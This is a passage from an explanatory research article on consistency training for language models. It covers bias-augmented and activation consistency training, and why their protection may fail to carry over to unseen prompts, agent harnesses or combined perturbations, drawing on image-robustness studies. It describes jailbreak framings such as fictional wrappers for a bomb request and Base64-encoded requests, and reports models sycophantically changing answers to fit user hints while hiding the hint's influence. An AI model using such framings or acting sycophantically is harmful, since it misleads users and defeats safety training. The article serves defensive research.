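# How far invariance training carries over to unseen prompts, tool formats and agent harnesses

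## Training a model to ignore irrelevant context

Consistency training is a family of methods for making a language model behave the same way whether or not its prompt contains some irrelevant text. The usual example of such text is a user's opinion. A model may answer a multiple-choice question correctly, then switch to a wrong option when the user asks again and says they like that option. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. On a question about oil spills and plants, the model reasoned that spills usually reduce the nutrients available, which supported option A. When the prompt leaned towards option B, the model argued that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients on balance, and it did not mention the hint. Across the whole test set, the model chose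 a wrong option 23 percentage points more often when the user suggested it.

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives the answer the user seems to want instead of the one it would otherwise give. Some use the word more broadly. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), for instance, includes flattery and mirroring a user's values. Consistency-training experiments mostly measure the narrow version, which is easy to do by counting changed multiple-choice answers.

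A jailbreak is a framing that gets a model to fulfil a request it refuses when asked plainly. For example, a model refuses a direct request for help building a bomb, then complies when the user asks for realistic fiction about building one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives this example and treats jailbreaks and sycophancy as the same kind of fault. In both, the model responds well to the bare request but badly when certain text surrounds it.

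### Clean and wrapped prompts

Developers train a language model in stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples chosen to shape behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, each example is a prompt $x$ with a desired response $y$, and training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to maximise

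$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $D$ is the dataset and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to $y$ after reading $x$. Every pair enters this sum separately. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, see a root of the trouble here: a sycophantic reply may look perfectly reasonable alone, and the fault only shows when someone sets it beside the reply to the same question without the opinion.

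Data augmentation is an old way to train for such relations. The developer takes a training example, alters it in a way that should leave the right answer unchanged, and trains on the altered copy as well. A rotated photograph of a cat, for example, is still a photograph of a cat. The developer hopes for invariance, which Pres and colleagues write as $f(g(x)) = f(x)$ for all $x$, where $f$ is the model and $g$ is the alteration.

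Consistency training applies the idea to prompts. A clean prompt contains only the request, such as "What is 2+2?". A wrapped prompt adds text to the same request, such as a claim that a maths expert usually answers 5. For jailbreaks, the clean prompt is a plainly harmful request, and in the wrapped prompt that request is hidden in a role-play script or a long list of innocent requests.

Someone has to decide that the added text is irrelevant, and that decision is sometimes debatable. One pair in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) uses a question about what to do with a small emergency fund. The wrapped version adds that the user is willing to take significant risks for higher returns, which a human adviser would want to know. The pair makes sense in that experiment, where the model had learned in training to recommend reckless investments, but the training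 procedure itself has no way to distinguish a distraction from a relevant fact.

### Matching the output: BCT

Bias-augmented consistency training, or BCT, is the simpler of the two main methods, and Chua and colleagues introduced it. The developer gives the model the clean prompt and samples a response. The developer then builds the wrapped prompt and fine-tunes the model to produce that same response when it sees the wrapped version. For one pair, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

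$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCT}}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x_{\mathrm{wrapped}}), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{\mathrm{clean}}).$$

Here $x_{\mathrm{clean}}$ and $x_{\mathrm{wrapped}}$ are the two prompts, $\theta_0$ is the weights before this training begins, $\theta$ is the weights as they change, $y$ is the response sampled from the original model, and $\sim$ means "drawn from". Training averages the loss over all pairs of prompts. If one also averages over many sampled responses, the loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of the original model's responses to the clean prompt and the new model's responses to the wrapped one. This divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the loss is lowest when the two distributions are the same.

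BCT doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, which helps where correct reasoning is hard to check. But if the model gets the clean question wrong, BCT trains it to get the wrapped question wrong in the same way. Africa and Mani point out that consistency doesn't make a model aligned, since a model can be consistently sycophantic. Irpan and colleagues dealt with this in their jailbreak data by keeping only the requests that the model refused when clean and fulfilled when wrapped, which left between 830 and 1,330 training examples depending on the model.

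Several details of the original recipe may affect how far the training carries over. Chua and colleagues used 10,000 pairs, half with written-out reasoning and half with only answers. They had GPT-4 write 64 slight paraphrases of the user's suggestion, added a negated version, and varied the suggestion's position in the prompt. They also picked the suggested option at random, so it was sometimes correct. If it had always been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid whatever the user suggested instead of ignoring the suggestion. To preserve ordinary instruction-following, they mixed in another 10,000 examples, again with responses from the model itself.

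BCT's target is the clean response, which the model wrote without seeing the hint. BCT therefore penalises obedience to the hint and, as a side effect, any mention of it. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) object to this penalty on mentions because a model might learn to stop mentioning a cue that still influences it.

### Why the model supplies its own targets

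A developer could skip the sampling and fine-tune on good responses written by people or by an earlier model. Irpan and colleagues name two ways such a fixed dataset goes stale. Specification staleness occurs when the developer changes its guidelines for the model's responses, so the dataset still trains the model to follow the old policy. Capability staleness occurs when the responses come from a model weaker than the one being trained, so training on them makes the stronger model less capable.

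Fresh sampling largely avoids specification staleness, because the training targets are the current model's own responses to clean prompts. The evidence on capability staleness is mixed. It can do serious damage when the responses come from a very old model, but may have little measurable effect when that model is recent. Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash against sycophancy on responses from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and its accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. Accuracy was 89.1% after training on the model's own fresh responses. In the jailbreak experiments, the stale responses came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, only one generation older. MMLU accuracy after stale and fresh training differed by half a percentage point, within the margin of error, and the model trained on stale data answered more of the harmless requests that merely look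 harmful (87.5% against 73.1% on one test set).

### Matching the internal state: patching and ACT

BCT targets only the text the model writes. Irpan and colleagues asked whether one could intervene earlier, on the computation that precedes the text. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each token position carries a vector of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads from that vector and adds to it. The values of these vectors are the model's activations. A user's opinion early in the prompt can affect the answer because later positions draw information from earlier ones, layer by layer.

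They first tested activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another and requires no training. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight Google model, on a clean question. They then ran the model on the wrapped question, replacing its activations with the recorded ones until it began its response. On MMLU questions with a user-suggested answer, the model avoided sycophancy 86% of the time with all layers patched, against 49% without patching. Patching only layer 20, an intermediate layer, gave 65%. They concluded that matching activations can reduce sycophancy, and that patching all layers works better because it leaves fewer ways for the wrapping text to affect the answer.

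In the paper's main text, Irpan, Turner and colleagues describe patching every token position in the prompt, but in the diagram caption and their summary post, they describe patching only the final tokens that both prompts share. They attribute the remaining 14% either to factual errors or to the model reading the suggestion after patching ended. The second explanation fits the narrower patch better, because patching every position would leave little of the suggestion to read. In either case, the test gives a rough upper bound but isn't a usable defence, because it needs the clean version of the prompt, which nobody has when a real user sends a wrapped one.

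Activation consistency training, or ACT, tries to build the effect of the patch into the weights. Its loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\| h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\mathrm{wrapped}}) - \mathrm{sg}\big(h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x_{\mathrm{clean}})\big)\right\|^2\right].$$

The vector $h_{\theta,t,l}(x)$ is the residual-stream activation at token position $t$ and layer $l$ when a model with weights $\theta$ reads prompt $x$. The double bars with the exponent give the squared distance between two such vectors, and $\mathbb{E}_{t,l}$ averages over all layers and the matching positions. The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ treats the clean activations as constants, so gradients flow only through the activations on the wrapped prompt. Without it, training could also reduce the distance by changing the model's behaviour on the clean prompt, which is the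 behaviour worth keeping.

The matching positions are only the longest run of final tokens that the two prompts share, because the model's behaviour diverged when Irpan and colleagues trained on all positions. Suppose the wrapped prompt opens with "I like answer A, but what do you think?" and then gives the question and its options. The shared ending covers the entire question, and the loss trains the activations at all those positions to match what they would have been without the user's remark. If the wrapper instead comes after the request, as in jailbreaks that append text, the shared ending shrinks to the few fixed tokens that close every user message, so ACT trains on far fewer positions. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens ACT against such jailbreaks, though ACT still mitigated them.

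ACT doesn't train on the model's response, so it needs no sampled targets, but it does require access to the model's internals. BCT doesn't, so Chua and colleagues could run it on GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The two methods did about equally well on sycophancy, but BCT did clearly better on jailbreaks.

### The general objective

Africa and Mani write both methods, and several others, as cases of one formula:

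$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\left[d\big(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),\, f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\big)\right].$$

Let $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ be two perturbations of a prompt $x$, $f_\theta$ the aspect of the model that should agree across the two versions, and $d$ a measure of disagreement. The objective is the average disagreement. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds a source $\mathcal{T}$ that supplies $\tau$ for each prompt, and expresses the known methods in this notation. For BCT, $f_\theta$ is the distribution over output tokens and $d$ is cross-entropy, the log loss given above. For ACT, $f_\theta$ is the residual stream and $d$ is squared distance. Other researchers have matched attention patterns, or just the rate at which the model shows some behaviour.

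A model that gives the same reply to every prompt would get a perfect score of zero on this formula, because its replies always match. BCT and ACT avoid this because one of their two "perturbations" leaves the prompt unchanged, and they hold the behaviour on that prompt fixed at the original model's. Pres and colleagues recommend the more general safeguard of training on an ordinary objective alongside the consistency term.

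### What a harness changes

So far the perturbation has been a sentence or paragraph that a user might type. Many models now work as agents, calling tools over many turns and using the results to decide what to do next, through software called a harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an agent harness, or scaffold, as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results. It distinguishes this from an evaluation harness, which runs tests and grades them. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the system prompt, tool descriptions and output format, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model. Anthropic's broader definition is more useful for studying what text reaches the model, because all of these parts shape that text.

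The harness includes the system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user writes anything, and the tool schema, which lists the names, arguments and descriptions of the functions an agent may call. One coding harness may offer separate tools for reading a file, editing it and running tests, while another may offer a single command line that does all three. The harness also determines whether tool results come back as a whole file, a truncated excerpt or a terse error message. It affects the number of turns too, so the same request may reach the model as the first message it sees or after a long record of earlier steps.

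Some harnesses also divide the task. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested a "map-reduce" harness, which splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate model call, or worker, and has a final call combine the answers. On multiple-choice safety questions, the splitting step mostly removed the answer options. Of 150 inputs to that step, 75 contained option markers, but at most five did at any one worker position. The workers therefore answered an open-ended question, and the final call, which still had the options, turned their answers into a choice. Most of the model calls never received the question as the benchmark's designers wrote it, even though nobody had added an opinion or a role-play script.

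Changing the harness can lower an agent's task success, for example because the model handles an unfamiliar tool format badly. It can also change safety behaviour, such as whether the model refuses a harmful request. Either can happen without the other. BCT and ACT were developed for safety behaviour in single prompts, where the wrapper was a short piece of text and the developer could produce the clean version by deleting it.

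In every version of the method, a person chooses the source $\mathcal{T}$. Irpan and colleagues list as a limitation that people still have to supply the clean prompts, the ways of wrapping them, and the filters that remove bad examples. Chua and colleagues recognized from the start that it is difficult to predict which biases a model will meet after release. Even a small departure from the source can weaken the benefit of training. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two models with the user's hint always placed before the question, and the benefit usually shrank considerably when they moved the hint to after the answer options. A new tool schema or a new way of dividing the task is a much larger departure. What does the trained model do when it meets a change its developers never put in the source?

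## Why the training objective does not constrain changes left off the list

The consistency loss can't answer that question, because it has no term for a change that the developer never sampled. The argument has three premises:

1. The loss depends only on the model's behaviour under the perturbations that the developer sampled.
2. Under any other perturbation, behaviour depends on what the network learned in pretraining and on which internal change brought the loss down.
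3. New harnesses and new framings lie outside what the developer sampled.

If all three hold, a low training loss gives no assurance about a new harness or a new framing.

The loss is an average over pairs of prompts from the source $\mathcal{T}$, so it depends only on the sampled perturbations. Two models that behave identically on every prompt $\mathcal{T}$ can produce have the same loss, even if one refuses and the other complies on all other prompts.

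Including a perturbation on the list isn't always enough either, because the average loss can be low even when the model fails on a rare perturbation. If disagreement runs from 0 to 1 and training brings its average down to 0.01, the model could still disagree completely with its clean behaviour on a perturbation that appears in one of every hundred pairs. If a perturbation makes up a share $p$ of the pairs, an average loss of $L$ guarantees only that the loss on that perturbation is at most $L/p$. The bound loosens as $p$ shrinks, and at $p=0$ there is no bound. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) similarly notes that a vision model can perform well on photographs on average but mishandle rare conditions such as extreme weather.

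New harnesses lie outside the training sample, but so does nearly every prompt, since users rarely type something that appears word for word in the training pairs. It matters more whether the new prompt comes from the same source as those pairs. If it does, a developer can estimate the average disagreement by testing on fresh pairs. With 1,000 fresh, independent pairs from $\mathcal{T}$, the measured disagreement will be within about 0.043 of the true average with at least 95% probability, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sample averages. This guarantee comes from the fresh test, and it covers only $\mathcal{T}$.

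To cover changes left off the list, one could treat whole perturbation families as random draws from a larger population of families. Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, object to this approach in image recognition. It assumes that the training families are a representative sample, which they consider as doubtful as the original assumption that test images resemble training images. The objection seems at least as strong for prompts, because developers choose the families they happen to think of, and a harness written next year had no chance of being selected.

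The form of the loss means that invariance training isn't guaranteed to carry over to a new harness. Whether it will fail to carry over is a question about real networks, and the answer may differ between kinds of change. The lack of a guarantee can't be read as a prediction of failure, because it applies to all supervised learning. A classifier's training loss doesn't constrain its answers on photographs outside the training set, yet classifiers routinely get new photographs right. Every prompt passes through the same weights, so an update that corrects the model on one prompt generally alters its behaviour on others, though the direction and size of that change are open questions.

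### Two models that look the same until training

A model small enough to solve by hand shows how the answer can depend on the inside of the network. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ stand for two cues that someone might add to a harmful request, say a role-play script and a false claim of authority. Each equals 1 when the cue is present and 0 when it is absent. The model computes a score

$$s = -1 + v\,(a_1 c_1 + a_2 c_2)$$

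and complies if $s$ is above 0. The weights $a_1$ and $a_2$ set how strongly the model registers each cue, and $v$ sets how strongly the combined signal pushes towards compliance. With no cue the score is $-1$ and the model refuses.

The developer knows about only the first cue. The clean score is $-1$ and the wrapped score is $-1 + v a_1$, so the loss, which is their squared difference, is $(v a_1)^2$ and doesn't depend on the weight $a_2$.

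Training could start from either of two models. Model A has $v = 1.5$ and $a_1 = a_2 = 1$. Model B has $v = 1$ and $a_1 = a_2 = 1.5$. The products $v a_1$ and $v a_2$ equal 1.5 in both, so the models give the same score on every input. Either cue alone produces a score of 0.5, and both models comply.

Gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, changes the weights as follows:

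$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -2 v a_1^2, \qquad \frac{da_1}{dt} = -2 v^2 a_1, \qquad \frac{da_2}{dt} = 0.$$

Multiplying the first equation by $2v$ and the second by $2a_1$ shows that $v^2$ and $a_1^2$ both fall at the rate $4v^2a_1^2$, so their difference, $v^2 - a_1^2$, stays constant. As the weight with the smaller magnitude approaches zero, so does the loss, and the square of the other weight approaches $|v^2 - a_1^2|$.

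| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $v^2 - a_1^2$ throughout | 1.25 | −1.25 |
| $v$ after training | 1.118 | 0 |
| $a_1$ after training | 0 | 1.118 |
| $a_2$ after training | 1 | 1.5 |
| Score with the trained cue | −1 (refuses) | −1 (refuses) |
| Score with the unseen cue | 0.118 (complies) | −1 (refuses) |

In model A, training removed the sensitivity to the first cue but left the link between cues and compliance intact. In model B, it removed that link, so neither cue affects compliance. Both models had the same training data and reached zero loss, but the correction transfers fully to the second cue in B and does not change the decision on that cue in A.

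The two models behaved identically before training, so no behavioural test at that stage could have predicted this. A small internal difference is enough to change the outcome. For starting points with $a_1 = a_2 = a$ and $va = 1.5$, the final score under the unseen cue is $-1 + \sqrt{2.25 - a^4}$ when $a$ is below about 1.22, and $-1$ above that. The score crosses zero near $a = 1.06$. Model A starts at $a = 1$, so a 6% larger starting value would have made it refuse.

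Model A's score did fall under the second cue, from 0.5 to 0.118. Measuring the score would therefore show a good deal of transfer, but counting refusals would show none. Most experiments on language models count decisions.

Matching internal states, as ACT does, doesn't remove the dependence. If the loss compares only the internal signal $a_1c_1 + a_2c_2$ on clean and wrapped prompts, it equals $a_1^2$. Training then drives $a_1$ to zero and leaves $v$ unchanged, so both models still comply under the unseen second cue, with a score of 0.5. If the loss adds the squared gaps in the signal and the score, which is closer to ACT's use of all layers, the models' scores under that cue differ again, at about 0.26 for A and about −0.28 for B.

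The example proves that opposite outcomes are possible, but not how common each one is. A real network has very many routes from prompt to response, and practical optimisers don't preserve $v^2 - a_1^2$ exactly. Model B's kind of correction can also block information that should affect the answer, because nothing that travels by that route has any effect when $v$ is zero.

### Why single changes don't cover combinations

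To cover new contexts, a developer might list many small changes and hope the model can handle any mixture of them. A new harness is usually such a mixture, since it changes the system prompt, the tool schema and the format of results together. Whether this hope is reasonable depends on where the trained invariance holds.

Write $g$ and $h$ for two changes and $f$ for the model's behaviour. Training on single changes of clean prompts aims at $f(gx) = f(x)$ and $f(hx) = f(x)$ for every clean prompt $x$. With both changes present, the prompt is $g(hx)$. To get from there back to $f(x)$ takes two steps:

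$$f(g(hx)) = f(hx) = f(x).$$

Training covered the second step, but the first requires invariance to $g$ on a prompt that $h$ has already changed, and no training pair contained such a prompt. The combination is safe if invariance to $g$ also holds on those prompts, but it may not be otherwise.

The simplest failure occurs when the score is $s = -1 + 2c_1c_2$. Each cue alone leaves the score at $-1$, so the loss on single cues is zero from the start and training changes nothing. Both cues together raise the score to 1, and the model complies. If one checks only decisions, a more ordinary failure can occur without any interaction between the cues. With $s = -1 + 0.8c_1 + 0.8c_2$, the score is $-0.2$ under either cue alone, so the model refuses, but 0.6 under both, so it complies.

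The mathematical theory of data augmentation avoids this problem by assumption. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) assumes that the allowed changes form a group. A group contains the change that does nothing, the combination of any two of its members, and an inverse that undoes each member. The rotations of an image are an example. The orbit of $x$ is the set of all versions of $x$ that the group can produce, and *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) describes an invariant function as one that is constant on each orbit.

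The augmented loss of Chen and colleagues averages over the entire group, so it includes every combination. They also show that one can make any function $f$ exactly invariant by averaging it over the orbit:

$$\bar f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{g}\,[f(gx)], \qquad \bar f(hx) = \mathbb{E}_{g}\,[f(ghx)] = \bar f(x).$$

The last step works only because $gh$ is a uniformly random member of the group whenever $g$ is. *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022) uses sets of changes that needn't form a group, and notes that averaging then gives only approximate invariance. Ordinary augmented training is even weaker, because it lowers the average loss over the group without averaging the model itself.

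A list of prompt edits is not a mathematical group. For example, the list "no change, $g$, $h$" lacks the combined edit $gh$. Adding a sentence also has no proper inverse, because an arbitrary prompt may not contain the sentence that the inverse would have to delete. A developer can add combined edits to the training set, but ten optional edits have 1,023 non-empty subsets, not counting different orders and positions.

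Mason and colleagues measured how well networks handle combinations of image corruptions. They trained networks on clean images and on images with one of six corruptions, including blur, inverted colours and a 90-degree rotation. They then tested the networks on 160 ordered combinations of two to six corruptions, using handwritten characters, small photographs of objects, and faces. Accuracy was close to the maximum on single corruptions, far above chance on pairs and still fairly good on triples, but rarely better than chance on combinations of five or six.

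Training did transfer to combinations of corruptions, but the transfer weakened as more were combined. Part of the decline arose because corruptions can destroy detail, which makes the image harder for anyone to recognise. Lost detail can't explain all of it, because accuracy also fell short of the ceiling on pairs made up only of corruptions that could be undone perfectly.

Their second comparison is more relevant to consistency training. One group of networks learned only to classify, while another had an additional loss that pulled together the internal representations of the same image under different corruptions and pushed apart those of different images. The additional loss improved performance on combinations of corruptions only slightly. On the handwritten characters, networks with more invariant representations across single corruptions weren't noticeably more accurate on combinations,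 though ordinary training did show this link on the object photographs. A modular network, with a separate component to undo each corruption, usually did best, but someone had to specify which corruptions were present so that the right components could run. The modular results also varied a lot between training runs, and the main charts show one run that Mason and colleagues picked from three for its teaching value, so the ranking of the methods is less reliable than the finding that the invariance loss had a weak effect.

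### What happened with image classifiers

Vision researchers encountered the problem of unlisted changes years before anyone applied consistency training to chatbots. Their experiments are a good test of the premise that behaviour under unlisted changes depends on the network, because researchers can specify a kind of image noise exactly and be certain they left it out of training. The networks were small by current standards, and many were trained from scratch on a single dataset.

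In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained standard ResNet-50 networks to sort photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair and airplane. Networks trained on one kind of distortion beat human observers on that distortion by a wide margin. On other distortions, they did sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse than a network with ordinary training.

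Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, looks much like uniform noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount. Yet a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other. Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on every distortion except one of the two noises. These networks did well on all eight distortions they had trained on, but having the other noise among them barely helped with the missing one. They scored 11 to 14% on it, while a network trained specifically on that noise scored above 70%.

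This is strong evidence that a moderately long list does not produce general robustness on its own. General robustness may still be possible, since people coped with most of the distortions better than networks with ordinary training did, even though many of the distortions were artificial and people were unlikely to have seen them before.

Transfer between perturbation types was uneven. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) studied adversarial perturbations, where an attacker searches for the most damaging change within a limit. An $\ell_\infty$ limit lets the attacker alter every pixel slightly. An $\ell_1$ limit caps the total change, so the attacker can alter a few pixels heavily. A third attacker could only rotate and shift the image.

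On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, how much training on one kind of change helped against another depended on the pair. A network without any defence got 0% right against either $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ pixel attacks. Training on $\ell_1$ attacks alone raised accuracy against the unseen $\ell_\infty$ attacks to 53.4%, while training on rotations and shifts left it at 0%. Training on $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone gave 71.0% accuracy against those attacks, but 16.4% when the attacker could use whichever of the two pixel attacks worked.

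Tramèr and Boneh examined a network trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which most pixels are exactly black. The network had learned a threshold in its first layer that ignored any pixel dimmer than the attacker's limit, so small changes to black pixels had no effect. An $\ell_1$ attacker could still push a few pixels over the threshold, and the defence failed. As in model A above, the correction was complete for the listed change but too specific to cover the others.

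The same threshold also made a low loss misleading. The usual attacks follow the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to small changes in each pixel. Below the threshold that gradient is zero, so gradient-based $\ell_1$ attacks got stuck. Against these attacks, the $\ell_\infty$-trained network had a lower training loss than networks trained directly on $\ell_1$ attacks, but it was less robust to stronger $\ell_1$ attacks that don't use gradients. Putting a perturbation type on the list therefore covers only the examples that the developer's search procedure can find.

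Tramèr and Boneh also proved that some pairs of perturbations conflict. In their theoretical setting, an image has one strong feature that usually matches the correct label and many weak features that each carry a little information. A small $\ell_\infty$ change can reverse all the weak features but not the strong one. A concentrated $\ell_1$ change can reverse the strong feature but has little effect on the weak ones as a group. No classifier can resist both attacks in this setting, and its error rate averaged over the two is at least one half, which is no better than ignoring the image. The conflict was milder on real images. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on both attacks classified 61.1% of images correctly when the attacker could choose between them. The best it could have done by matching the networks trained on each attack alone was 66.2%.

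Training on two kinds of change separately protects almost as well against some blends of the two, but not all. A blended attack splits the allowed budget between two kinds of change, so neither is at full strength. When the attack blended pixel noise with rotation and shifting, the accuracy of networks trained on both kinds separately fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. When it blended $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ noise, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh had proved that blends of these two noise types add nothing against a linear classifier, and they took the small drop as a sign that the networks behave almost linearly near the data.

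Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, looked for a rule for predicting transfer. They suspected that a change's similarity to those used in training mattered more than whether it was on the list. In a first test, they left motion blur out of training. Training on images overlaid with shifted copies of themselves still made networks more robust to motion blur, presumably because the overlay looks like blur, while training on colour changes didn't help.

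To measure similarity, they passed images through a trained network before and after a change, and recorded the average shift in the network's last hidden layer. Call this shift $F(t)$ for a change $t$. Their minimal sample distance between a set of training changes $A$ and a type of test corruption $c$ is

$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}} = \min_{a \in A} \big\lVert F(a) - \mathbb{E}[F(c)] \big\rVert.$$

The minimum uses only the training change closest to the average instance of the corruption. Mintun and colleagues chose it over a distance between averages after training on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise (random bright and dark pixels). Error on impulse noise stayed low until the noise's share of the training images was almost zero, so a few relevant examples were enough even among many unrelated ones.

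They then trained networks on 512 different sets of changes and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark with 15 corruptions. For 12 of the 15, the distance predicted the error with a rank correlation above 0.6. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much between ordinary images.

If training methods succeed on a benchmark because its corruptions resemble the changes used in training, they should do less well on dissimilar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues built a benchmark of dissimilar corruptions to complement ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to a large photograph collection. They selected the 10 of 30 new corruptions that were furthest from those in ImageNet-C, and adjusted the strengths so that both sets would be about equally hard for a network with standard training. They fixed the selection procedure before looking at how any of the special training methods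 performed.

| Training images | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new corruptions | Lead over standard training, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment (learned mixtures of common edits) | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 and 2.0 points |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 and 1.1 points |
| AugMix (overlays of several edited copies) | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 and 5.3 points |
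| DeepAugment with AugMix (edits inside another network, plus overlays) | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 and 9.4 points |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix performed equally well on the old benchmark but differed on the new one. Nearly all of Patch Gaussian's advantage came from corruptions that resemble its own noise. AugMix, which uses a broader range of edits, kept more than half of its lead on the new benchmark. Several networks whose robustness didn't come mainly from augmentation showed no consistent drop there, which suggests that the new corruptions weren't simply harder.

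The distance measure has flaws. It placed one of the new corruptions, a kind of dark speckle, far from impulse noise even though the two are similar in concept, and every augmentation method did well on it. Without that corruption and a checkerboard pattern, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have scored almost the same as standard training. Mintun and colleagues reasonably concluded that the changes themselves need a held-out test set. When a benchmark tests robustness to new kinds of change, its sample size is the number of kinds it includes, however many images it contains.

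Later methods produced much larger gains on changes left out of training. In *VITA*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2022) mixed slightly rotated, cropped or shifted images with adversarial noise and with the output of an image generator trained on both. They also added a consistency term to the loss. They kept all 15 CIFAR-10-C test corruptions out of training, and the average error across four network designs fell from 29.0% to 9.7%, compared with 12.5% for AugMix.

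That rules out any general claim that training on one set of changes can't help with another. It is less clear how far the gains would extend, because CIFAR-10-C is the benchmark on which Mintun and colleagues found that similarity mattered so much. In a preliminary test by Chen, Wen and colleagues, adding adversarial perturbations from some images to others helped particularly against noise corruptions, as expected if similarity explains part of the gain.

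### Mismatched generalization in language models

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt made an early version of this argument for language models in *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* (2023). They used the term mismatched generalization for cases where a prompt falls outside the safety training data but within the much wider range of text that pretraining covered. Their best-known example is a harmful request in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into an unreadable string of letters and digits. A large model has learned enough Base64 in pretraining to decode the request and act on it, but if its safety training consisted mostly of ordinary language, it may not refuse the encoded request.

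An image classifier given an unfamiliar kind of noise typically loses its ability to recognise the object, which makes it less useful for any purpose. A language model given a harmful request in an unfamiliar encoding may still be able to carry it out but no longer refuse, which is worse for safety. A more capable model can have more of these gaps, because it understands more formats that its safety training did not include.

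Pretraining can also help a correction carry over to new prompts. Geirhos and colleagues' networks had no earlier training that might have linked one kind of noise to another, whereas a language model has been trained on many ways of expressing the same thought. If its internal representation of a new prompt is similar to that of a prompt in the training pairs, a correction learned on the training prompt has a good chance of applying to the new one. This seems most likely when the new prompt paraphrases one already on the list.

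## Transfer to unseen wordings and prompt templates

A paraphrase changes the wording of a request but not the task, so it is about the mildest change to a prompt. Researchers usually study paraphrases with templates, which are fixed texts with slots for the details of each question. In one question from COPA, a small test of reasoning about causes, the model is given the sentence "My view of the movie screen was blocked" and must choose whether the cause was a couple whispering in the row behind or a tall person sitting in front. Here are two templates for this question, with *S* for the sentence and *A* and *B* for the causes.

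| | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Options last | Exercise: choose the most plausible alternative. *S* because... *A* / *B* |
| Options first | "*A*" or "*B*"? *S*, because |

A person would give the same answer to both, but language models often don't.

### Training on many templates at once

In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) compared several training methods for removing this sensitivity. They trained on 48 datasets, covering tasks such as question answering, summarisation and sentiment classification, and tested on 11 datasets from other kinds of task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each test dataset had its own templates, so both the tasks and the templates were new to the models. The four models were Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 0.6B and 8B (sizes in billions of parameters). None had previously been trained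 to follow instructions.

The baseline used one template per dataset. Three alternatives used many templates and differed only in how they grouped examples into batches, the sets of examples that the model processes together during training. "All shuffled" mixed questions and templates at random. "All in one batch" put every version of a question into the same batch. "One at a time" used a single template in each batch.

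Two further methods added a term to the loss. *Prompt perturbation consistency learning*, or PPCL, comes from *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (2024). It trains on the correct answer under each wording and also penalises differences between the output distributions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(\bar p_1 \,\|\, \bar p_2), \qquad \mathrm{JS}(p\|q) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(p\|m) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(q\|m), \quad m = \tfrac12(p+q).$$

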